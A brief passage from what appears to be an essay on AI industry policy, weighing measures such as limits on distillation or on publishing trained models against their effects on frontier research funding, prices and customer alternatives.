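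Keeping followers behind would take different measures, such as stricter limits on distillation or on publishing trained models. These would protect the profits that pay for frontier research, but would also raise prices and remove the alternative customers would need most if the balance collapsed.
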